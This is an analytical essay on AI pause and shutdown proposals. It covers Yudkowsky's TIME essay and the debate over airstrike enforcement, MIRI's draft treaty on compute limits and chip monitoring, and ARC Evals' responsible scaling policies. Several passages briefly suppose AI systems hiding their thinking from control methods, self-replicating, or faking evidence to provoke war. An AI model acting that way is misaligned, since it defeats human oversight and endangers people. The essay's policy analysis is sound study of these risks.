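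OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential", as quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). He discussed the letter by video at an MIT event on 13 April, in what Business Insider called one of his only public responses to it. He agreed with parts of it, and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between training and releasing it, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*. But he thought the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023).

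Altman's six months came after training, while FLI wanted companies to wait before training the next model. His example therefore shows that OpenAI was careful about releases, which was not the main issue. He also said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, according to The Decoder (2023). If so, a promise not to start for a few months would have constrained the company less than the public argument suggested.

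Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) teased Altman in May for demanding nuance and then signing a 22-word statement. The joke is a little unfair, because a request to stop work has to specify which work in a way that a statement of concern does not.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, would not commit to a pause when he was asked about the letter on a podcast that week, according to Mollman (2023). Alphabet also owns DeepMind, but Pichai's answer does not show what DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought.

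Hassabis had said before the letter that DeepMind might have a responsibility to pause at some point. He later told an interviewer that he had refused to sign because a six-month moratorium would not help. He argued that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world needed to, including China, and he asked who would have monitored a pause. He added that a pause could make things worse, and gave the example of a ten-year moratorium during which chips kept improving. FLI had not answered his good questions about China and monitoring in the letter. The ten-year example is much less relevant to a request for six months. Hassabis gave this account much later, so it may be tidier than his thinking in March 2023.

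By the same account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also refused to sign. His reasons are less clear. That autumn, an opponent of responsible scaling policies complained that Amodei was using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

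## The case for an indefinite worldwide shutdown and the dispute over enforcement

Unlike Demis Hassabis, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would help a little, but he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He made this case in TIME on 29 March in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). His two sentences on how countries would enforce the halt drew far more attention than his reasons for it.

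### The argument

Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are on course to build AI that is smarter than humans. They could cross the dangerous line without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance where it lies.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. Even its makers cannot interpret the enormous arrays of numbers inside it.
3. A superhuman AI that did not care about people would use their atoms for something else, and they would lose any fight against it.
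4. Making superhuman AI safe could take decades. AI research took more than 60 years to get this far, and safety could reasonably take at least half as long.
5. Researchers cannot learn from a first failure, because it would kill them and everyone else.
6. It does not matter which country builds the system, since it would kill people everywhere.

He concluded that the halt must be indefinite and must cover every country and every military.

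The 30 years in the fourth premise come from a loose comparison, and ten years or a hundred would barely change the argument, since either is far longer than six months. The fifth premise matters more. Engineers usually make things safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing the fault. Anyone who expects early AI failures to be survivable and informative has a reason to prefer careful testing to a shutdown. Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that some control methods will work on weaker systems and then fail on much smarter ones, which may hide their thinking until it is too late.

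The second premise also drew criticism. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay, posted on a forum he founded, pointed out that OpenAI considered GPT-4 better aligned than GPT-3, although it was far more capable. Another replied that the trend could reverse once models became powerful enough. The evidence from GPT-4 counts against a claim that alignment always gets worse as models become more capable, but Yudkowsky was worried about systems that nobody had built yet.

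In a podcast interview the day after the essay appeared, he said that GPT-5 would probably not end the world. He still wanted to stop at GPT-4 because training methods would keep improving under any limit on compute, so a later limit would leave less time before models became dangerous. He also thought companies might build the next models into so many products that stopping would become harder. These reasons address the objection that a pause in 2023 came too early.

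### The measures

Yudkowsky asked for much more than FLI had:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs
- the closure of all large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that companies use to train AI
- a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years
- tracking of every GPU sold
- immediate agreements between countries, to stop the banned work from moving abroad

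The ceiling has to fall because training methods become more efficient. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given model every year. After three years, a fixed ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that used to need 8 × 10²⁵, so regulators would have to cut the ceiling to an eighth to keep blocking the same models. After ten years they would have to cut it to about 10²² FLOP. Far more organisations could afford a run of that size, and inspectors would have many more computers to watch.

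Yudkowsky did not say what conditions would end the halt. He would have liked an exception for AI trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet, but would give it up if it complicated matters. He said on the podcast that he hoped to make people more intelligent. He called this a "Hail Mary" pass but thought it more likely to go well than building a very smart machine.

He did not expect governments to agree to any of this. He wrote the essay because friends told him that people outside the technology industry often suggested not building the AI when they first heard of the danger.

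### The enforcement passage

Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a war and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of such an exchange if that made large training runs less likely.

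Some readers saw this as ordinary treaty enforcement. Others saw a plan to bomb countries that had never agreed to the treaty, or even encouragement for private citizens to attack AI companies.

Yudkowsky defended the passage on Twitter soon afterwards, in posts reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He argued that every law is backed by force, since people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He said an effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had stated this harm openly so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty did not justify it. But he refused to call this "violence", because people who say they oppose violence do not usually mean they want to abolish the police.

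One LessWrong commenter could not understand that distinction, because a bullet fired by police is just as deadly as any other. The commenter sympathised with Yudkowsky's bluntness, though, and argued that anyone who wants a treaty to work must support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails. They had not signed either letter or any similar appeal, because they expected that without enforcement only the most ethical developers would stop.

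### Countries that never joined

The comparison between the treaty and domestic law works best for a country that signs the treaty and then cheats, but Yudkowsky had written about a country outside the agreement. One commenter on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on a forum for effective altruists wrote that they knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member unless the non-member attacks first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The commenter thought Israel had been right to attack but pointed out that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it.

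Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to strike a non-member would be "extraordinary". But he thought a plan that needed every country's consent was impossible, because a single refusal would be enough to kill everyone.

This is the weakest part of his defence. The UN Security Council can authorise force against a country whatever treaties it has signed, but Yudkowsky's own example of a country that refuses to join was Russia, which could veto a resolution authorising force. A strike on Russia might still be justified if he is right about the danger, but would be hard to call lawful.

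### Nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed a nuclear strike in his TIME article. He said the alliance would use conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

He also argued that an explicit threat would make war less likely. In his example, Britain, the United States and China believe that a Russian data centre could kill everyone, and they would attack it even if Russia promised to respond with nuclear weapons. It would therefore be much safer if Russia knew this before it started building. In 2026 he applied the same reasoning to North Korea, which he thought would probably not retaliate because it would not survive if it did.

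He is right that people who attribute a nuclear strike to the TIME essay are misquoting it, but he was partly responsible for the confusion. On a podcast before the essay, he had imagined a world in which humanity survived and the United States and China had agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reproduced his later retraction, in which he apologized "for that phrasing" and wrote that he had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse the policy.

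### Private violence

The argument over Yudkowsky's TIME essay started again in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Yudkowsky condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and complained that opponents kept quoting him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he had never used. TIME had given him only one day to write the essay, but he thought he had made it clear that he meant governments enforcing a ban, not "some guy with a truck bomb".

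His main argument was that private violence could not prevent extinction. If one AI company disappeared, the others would buy its chips. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. Even a national ban would not be enough, because an AI trained in Iceland could kill people everywhere. He had raised this point with people proposing a ban on new American data centres, who later added limits on chip exports to their proposal. Attacks would also make the public less sympathetic to the movement.

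Several readers were uneasy about the argument that violence does not work, and asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of it if it did. According to one of them, he said no and pointed to his older essay on why good ends do not justify bad means. Another commenter, defending lawful local campaigns, argued that closing a single leading laboratory might gain months for legislation or research. If such a delay is valuable, the claim that violence would not work is not enough to rule it out, and the moral objection is also needed.

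In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, debated the passage with John Alioto, an AI engineer. Shapira argued that Yudkowsky's policy involves violence only if somebody defies the treaty, so it is misleading to describe the whole policy as a call for violence. Alioto argued that violent language discredits whoever uses it, though he did not blame Shapira or his allies for the attack on Altman's house. He preferred the example of Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons. He also objected that Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies, non-members or data centre workers.

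Shapira is right that asking governments to enforce a ban does not give anyone else permission to attack. But he kept describing the target as a country that had violated the treaty, and Alioto was right to reply that Yudkowsky's words also covered countries that had never joined it. It is also hard to show that an essay from 2023 contributed to an attack three years later.

### Reactions among people who shared the worry

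Yudkowsky's supporters admired his candour, and some implied that other researchers were hiding similar views. One sympathetic blogger thought the shutdown was the only sane proposal for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs, but was less certain of doom and would have left out the two widely quoted sentences.

Some supporters of the shutdown also supported the pause letter. Nate Soares had signed it, and another supporter of the essay planned to sign it to build momentum and show people what others believed. This supporter would have preferred a letter in which each laboratory and government promised to stop on the condition that enough others did.

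The harshest criticism from inside the movement was that Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear blackmail. One effective altruist asked readers to imagine China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1 per cent, since giving in would invite more ultimatums. The critic argued that it would probably hide its data centres and speed up its research, and China would then have to back down or start a war. The critic also worried that an AI seeking to destroy humanity could provoke a nuclear war by faking evidence of a hidden computing cluster.

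Defenders replied that a coalition would try diplomacy and sanctions long before any airstrike, and that it would be enforcing a general rule, not extorting concessions. The critic answered by comparing two treaties that are identical except that one provides for bombing data centres in countries with nuclear weapons. The critic argued that the treaties differ only when such a country builds a cluster and every peaceful measure has failed, which is when the threat is most dangerous. The critic accepted that the threat might work if an AI had already killed millions of people, because both sides would then see large clusters as weapons.

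This comparison leaves out deterrence. A nuclear-armed country has less reason to stay within the limits if it knows that nobody will attack its data centres. But a threat only deters a country that believes it, and in 2023 few governments would have believed that anybody would risk nuclear war over a training run.

Other people feared that the essay would discredit AI safety. A commenter on the Twitter posts concluded that Yudkowsky had not called for violence but was "dancing fairly close to the line", and worried that AI companies would stop listening to alignment researchers. Another researcher expected the essay to alienate people who cared about safety but also wanted to use AI for good. That researcher soon saw a chance that investment in alignment would grow substantially, because the essay had drawn unexpected attention, including from Jeff Bezos, who had started following Yudkowsky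 on Twitter. A reporter also raised the essay at a White House briefing.

One effective altruist showed the essay to four friends outside the movement to test the fear that its mention of airstrikes would lead readers to dismiss its warning. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but favoured a drastic slowdown because experts took the possibility seriously. Another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought. Four friends are too few to settle the question, but at least these two responded to the warning despite the airstrikes.

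### The press version

Some outlets were less careful than the critics in the movement. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke countries that won't stop" their research. It quoted both of his sentences on enforcement, but neither contained this threat. It also described a wider war as the inevitable result of his plan, though he hoped a clear warning would prevent one.

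Vice had a stronger point about conventional airstrikes. China and the United States were already on bad terms, and an attack by either on a data centre in the other's territory would start a war. The distinction between launching a nuclear weapon and provoking someone else to launch one would matter much less to the people attacked, though it is very important for judging what Yudkowsky advocated.

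Latin Times reported that Yudkowsky considered a shutdown more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, which is close to what he wrote in his essay. Business Insider led with his demand to "shut it all down" and his complaint that the pause letter did not go far enough. Readers of the two outlets could form quite different ideas of the essay.

### How likely catastrophe has to be

The argument for stopping does not require Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. A LessWrong commenter compared AI to a flight that is worth 10 units to a passenger, where dying costs 1,000. If the chance of survival is *x*, the flight is worth taking only when

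10*x* − 1000(1 − *x*) > 0,

which means that *x* must be above about 99 per cent. With the same numbers for AI, anybody who puts the risk of extinction above about 1 per cent should want to slow down. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of waiting. One opponent of the shutdown, who also put the risk at about 1 per cent, thought a halt could cost hundreds of millions of lives by delaying medicines that extend life.

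The argument for airstrikes must also account for the risk that bombing a computing cluster starts a nuclear war. If a strike is certain to remove the danger, it is worthwhile only when the chance that the cluster causes extinction is greater than the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, multiplied by the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. If the chance of nuclear war is 20 per cent and the war would be half as bad as extinction, the cluster must have more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. But if extinction is a hundred times worse than nuclear war, because it also rules out all future generations, a chance above 0.2 per cent is enough.

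Two people can agree about the overall danger from AI and still disagree about an airstrike on a computing cluster. The critic who complained of nuclear blackmail thought the chance that any single cluster would cause the apocalypse was minuscule. Yudkowsky's best reply is that ignoring one cluster would encourage other countries to build their own, so the estimated risk of leaving it alone should include the chance that the whole ban collapses.

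Support for the policy does not depend on Yudkowsky's higher estimate of the risk, since Shapira defends it while putting the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by 2050 at around 50 per cent. But another effective altruist, who put the risk below 20 per cent, called the policy "absolutely insane". A third argued that people whose estimates are far above those of most experts should be wary of extreme actions, even after adjusting for the disagreement. He or she found it much less worrying to recommend such actions to governments, because governments also hear from experts with more typical views.

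### Whether every treaty rests on force

Yudkowsky's defenders often argued that all binding agreements ultimately depend on violence. That is roughly true of laws within a country, but most treaties work differently. As one effective altruist pointed out, countries usually respond to a breach with economic sanctions or by withdrawing their own cooperation. If one country raises its tariffs, for example, the others can raise theirs.

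Retaliation of that kind would be useless against a country building superintelligence, since a second superintelligence would only add to the danger. Imposing sanctions and cutting off the country's chip supply would make more sense, and might be enough if it could not make advanced chips itself. A coalition would need force only against a country that already had the chips and could withstand the sanctions.

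Efforts to limit nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and both sides have cited them. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2026 that countries had greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global tyranny, and MIRI has since drafted a treaty to confine AI chips to supervised data centres. His critic on the effective altruists' forum noted that countries had done this without agreeing to bomb everybody suspected of having a reactor. But North Korea still built its bombs, and the rest of the world survived. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody gets a second try with superintelligence, an AI treaty would have to prevent every such failure.

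## MIRI's turn from alignment research to an international halt

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to agree to the shutdown he proposed in TIME. In January 2024, ten months after the essay, MIRI announced that persuading them would be its top priority.

Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It later worked on building a research community, on theory, and on a more practical research programme. Soares said in December 2020 that the practical programme had "largely failed".

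### Why MIRI changed course

In its January 2024 update, MIRI gave two reasons for turning from alignment research to seeking an international halt. First, it thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent extinction. Second, GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and when MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

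MIRI had also become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's essay was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum in December 2023 by asking the guests, who included MIRI's Malo Bourgon, how likely they thought doomsday was. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still told the senators that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making AI systems safe.

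A week of web traffic and a senator's question show that people were curious, but not that they were willing to stop an industry. MIRI knew this, and wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

Its new priorities were:

1. **Policy:** make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
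2. **Communications:** explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work.
3. **Research:** continue some alignment research, and do technical work that helps with the other two.

If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Someone who opposed stopping in 2024 could still support this.

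Soares moved from chief executive to president, and Bourgon, the chief operating officer, replaced him, according to a 2024 newsletter by Stewart, a new member of the communications team. In a footnote to the January update, Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired to manage its research, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She also expected more from convincing decision makers at the laboratories than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

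Some sympathetic readers had doubts too. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to policy and outreach. Another supporter was alarmed when MIRI dropped its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical alignment research. In a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, they described drafting an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research should be ready in case AI could one day speed it up. After talking to the team, they decided that the team would be better off on its own than in an organisation "not hopeful about their work".

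### A blunt message

In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy whose stated objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any strong bill, so it wanted policymakers to first understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their children.

Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It replied that many other organisations already were, that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as an international halt. It also claimed that many people at those organisations agreed with it in private but said something weaker in public. MIRI did not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

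MIRI decided not to invest in protests or in demonstrating frightening AI abilities. It also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limited.

By December 2024, MIRI was expanding its new communications and technical governance teams. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, about what it had spent annually since 2019. Its reserves of $16 million would last just over two years. The main uncertainty was whether donors who had funded alignment research would also fund a campaign to stop AI.

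### The draft agreement: limits on training

The technical governance team published the most detailed version of MIRI's proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country and would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the inspections.

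The rules for a training run depend on how much compute it uses:

- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** anyone may train without permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must report the run in advance, let officials examine the code and data, and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present and approve it.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** the treaty bans the run, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

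For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP.

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs that use more than about a twentieth of the compute that went into GPT-4. FLI's letter would have let companies keep training models as powerful as GPT-4, but the treaty would forbid even repeating GPT-4's training run. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and to leave a margin for better training methods. People could keep using existing models.

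### Finding and watching the chips

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to house the chips in a declared, supervised facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Countries would have 120 days to find clusters above this limit and move them if necessary. The owners would keep ownership of the chips and could use them remotely.

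The number 16 comes from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A run of 10²² FLOP would therefore take

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years, which makes it impractical to break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape supervision.

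Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the banned level in about 12 days, and 100 in four months. One such run might be harmless, since the limit is deliberately below the level the researchers consider dangerous, but a country that wasn't caught could continue.

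New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a declared job to see whether the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

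Members can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this serious gap by having both countries gather their own intelligence and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious, but that is weaker evidence than an inspection would provide.

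### Limits on research

In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the ceiling on training compute as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues also want to stop research into better methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP three years later, and people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers.

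The treaty would therefore restrict research on:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training across many small sites
- more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them

Researchers could still work on specific applications, such as drug discovery. Governments would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make this monitoring possible. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

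A month later, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis on its blog suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing ability might fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using only 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a year later. This strengthens the case for restricting research, but it also means that a few successful violations could quickly make the training limits useless.

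### Responses to violations

The treaty allows members to use force against anyone who is trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. This is close to what the TIME essay proposed, but with more intermediate steps and restrictions.

| | TIME essay, 2023 | Draft agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Shut them all down | Keep them running under supervision |
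| Steps before force | None listed | Usually sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Last resort | Airstrike on a rogue data centre | Cyberattack, seizure of chips or military strike |
| Limits on force | None listed | Must be proportionate, publicly explained and end with the threat; no annexation |
| Nuclear war | Accept some risk of it | The article on enforcement does not discuss it |

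A member could attack without the Executive Council's permission, although the council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That justification is weak, because Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack.

Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but that promise would not bind a country outside the agreement. The drafters cite American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases provide little evidence about the consequences of attacking a country that does. The draft's rules for using force are better than the essay's, but they do not solve the problem of nuclear retaliation.

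A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

### The book and the 2026 campaign

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached the New York Times best-seller lists that month. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar case in *The Problem*, a free introduction published by MIRI. They argued that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence will probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.

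Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough for governments to act, which is much less certainty than the book's title suggests.

MIRI tried to reach a wider public in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would become interested in the risk of extinction. It also published an opinion piece in The Hill asking the American government to lead a global halt, and its technical governance team wrote six papers for a workshop at a machine learning conference. Soares or Bourgon made every public appearance MIRI listed for that spring, in line with its 2024 plan to rely less on Yudkowsky.

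It is hard to tell how much the campaign has achieved. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a representative conceded that donors could learn little about MIRI's next projects from its past work, because it intended to try things it had never done.

### Whether alignment is really out of reach

One commenter on the January 2024 update thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had tried original approaches, many with similar assumptions, and so considered their failure weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The commenter compared them to physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it.

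A commenter defending MIRI was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, but admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention without that assumption. This concession is important because somebody who expects a solution in ten years could reasonably prefer a shorter pause or more money for research.

Another critic, commenting on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of compute. These mistakes do not show that alignment is easy, but MIRI's treaty is practical only because he was wrong about compute. If a small group could build such an AI in a basement with little compute, inspectors could not find it.

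AI systems might also do the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause would suffice. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with the job. Automated research looks more plausible than it did in 2024, because an OpenAI model has solved a famous open mathematical problem, according to MIRI's newsletter. But nobody can check a plan for aligning superintelligence as reliably as mathematicians can check a proof.

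### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs, then adding limits as trust grows. They expect leaders to want a halt once they understand the danger. This may be optimistic, since a leader could accept that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and still fear a rival's superintelligence more.

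Some people who share MIRI's concern want to slow the race rather than halt it. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, under which several companies would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Governments may find this easier to accept because they would not have to give up superintelligence. MIRI's drafters agree that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but do not think anyone can count on it being long enough.

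They also argue that a smaller agreement would not last. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates support including more countries, but a two-year delay would still help anyone who thinks alignment is nearly solved.

There are some signs of political movement. Senator Bernie Sanders complained in April 2026 that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat of extinction. By September, there were bills in both the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). MIRI has also collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures who want international cooperation on AI, though supporting cooperation in general is much easier than letting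 American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### Who would hold the power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse central control of AI chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present race is more dangerous. Whoever builds an aligned superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, they say, and one to ten people might control it. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight to prevent abuse.

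This is a good answer to people who would otherwise let the race continue. It is less convincing to smaller countries, because the United States and China could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The drafters kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. Giving other members a vote on amendments would spread power but make it harder to tighten the limits when training methods improved.

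## Responsible scaling: committing to pause only when tests show danger

MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs regardless of test results. Other worried researchers proposed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in the autumn of 2023, under which a company could keep building more powerful models until it found a reason to stop in its tests.

### The five parts

The idea came from ARC Evals, the evaluation group of the Alignment Research Center, and from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who did much of the intellectual work. ARC Evals published its proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. The proposal now appears under METR's name because the group became an independent nonprofit called METR that December.

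In an RSP, a developer states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling. ARC Evals used "scaling" to cover larger training runs, better prompts, new tools and fine-tuning, which is extra training on a finished model. FLI's letter covered only the training runs.

A good RSP was to cover five things:

- **Limits:** which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be
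- **Protections:** what the company needs in place to contain a catastrophe
- **Evaluation:** how it will catch early warning signs in time
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and the protections cannot quickly catch up
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the company keeps its promises, and what prevents it from changing them hastily or in secret

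### The bioweapons example

Somebody with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already. ARC Evals worried that a future language model might supply the expertise to people who lack it, by talking them through laboratory procedures. Its example works as a decision procedure:

1. The company tests how much the model helps. Simeon Campos, who had signed the pause letter, quotes one possible limit from ARC Evals in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023): most people with any life sciences degree could develop a bioweapon with the AI about as well as specialists with PhDs can without it.
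2. If the model falls short of the limit, the company may keep selling it and train a stronger one, which it must test in turn.
3. If the model reaches the limit, the company asks two questions. Can it stop every user, including its own staff, from getting this help? And can it stop malicious actors from stealing the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model?
4. The answers determine what the company does next.

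| | The company can protect the weights | The company cannot protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **It can prevent misuse** | Deploy the model and continue scaling | Secure the weights as far as possible, and develop no more models with this ability until security is good enough |
| **It cannot prevent misuse** | Do not deploy the model, even inside the company | Do not deploy it, secure the weights as far as possible, and develop no more such models |

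In this example, only poor security stops further scaling. A company that can protect its weights but cannot prevent misuse must not release the model, though it may train another. This makes some sense because a terrorist gets no help from a model that nobody can use or steal. But a thief could remove the safeguards, so the company needs good security before it builds a dangerous model. Since it can only test models that already exist, its tests have to give warning before models become dangerous.

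ARC Evals also discussed models that could acquire money or computing power, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. Such a model might spread like a computer worm, and a company without very strong security might have to pause. Adequate protection against models that could cause human extinction, or that could speed up progress towards such models by automating AI research, might depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. If tests found these abilities, an RSP might therefore commit the company to an indefinite pause. Yudkowsky wanted every company to begin such a pause without waiting for test results.

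### A middle ground, and the edit of 26 October

ARC Evals wanted RSPs to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups could agree to run the tests without agreeing on how dangerous the next few models would be. People who expected danger soon would expect the tests to stop companies soon, while those who thought the danger far-fetched would expect the tests to find nothing, so the promise to pause would be little burden.

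Responsible scaling depends on accurate tests, as ARC Evals admitted. ARC Evals called the science of such tests very new and was not sure that anyone could build tests that caught early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. The approach also did less to address the concerns of somebody like Yudkowsky, who thought that a company could cross the dangerous line without noticing.

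ARC Evals revised its proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) on 26 October after readers complained. *Responsible scaling practices*, a copy that seems to preserve the original wording, describes RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" and one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe. In the new version, ARC Evals wrote that wide adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk compared with business as usual. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, "now or in the future".

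The edit also weakened the claim about what adopting an RSP shows about a company. In the original version, adoption was meant to be a reliable signal that the developer would recognise when scaling had become too dangerous, and react. In the edited version, it was "ideally" a signal of how likely the developer was to do so.

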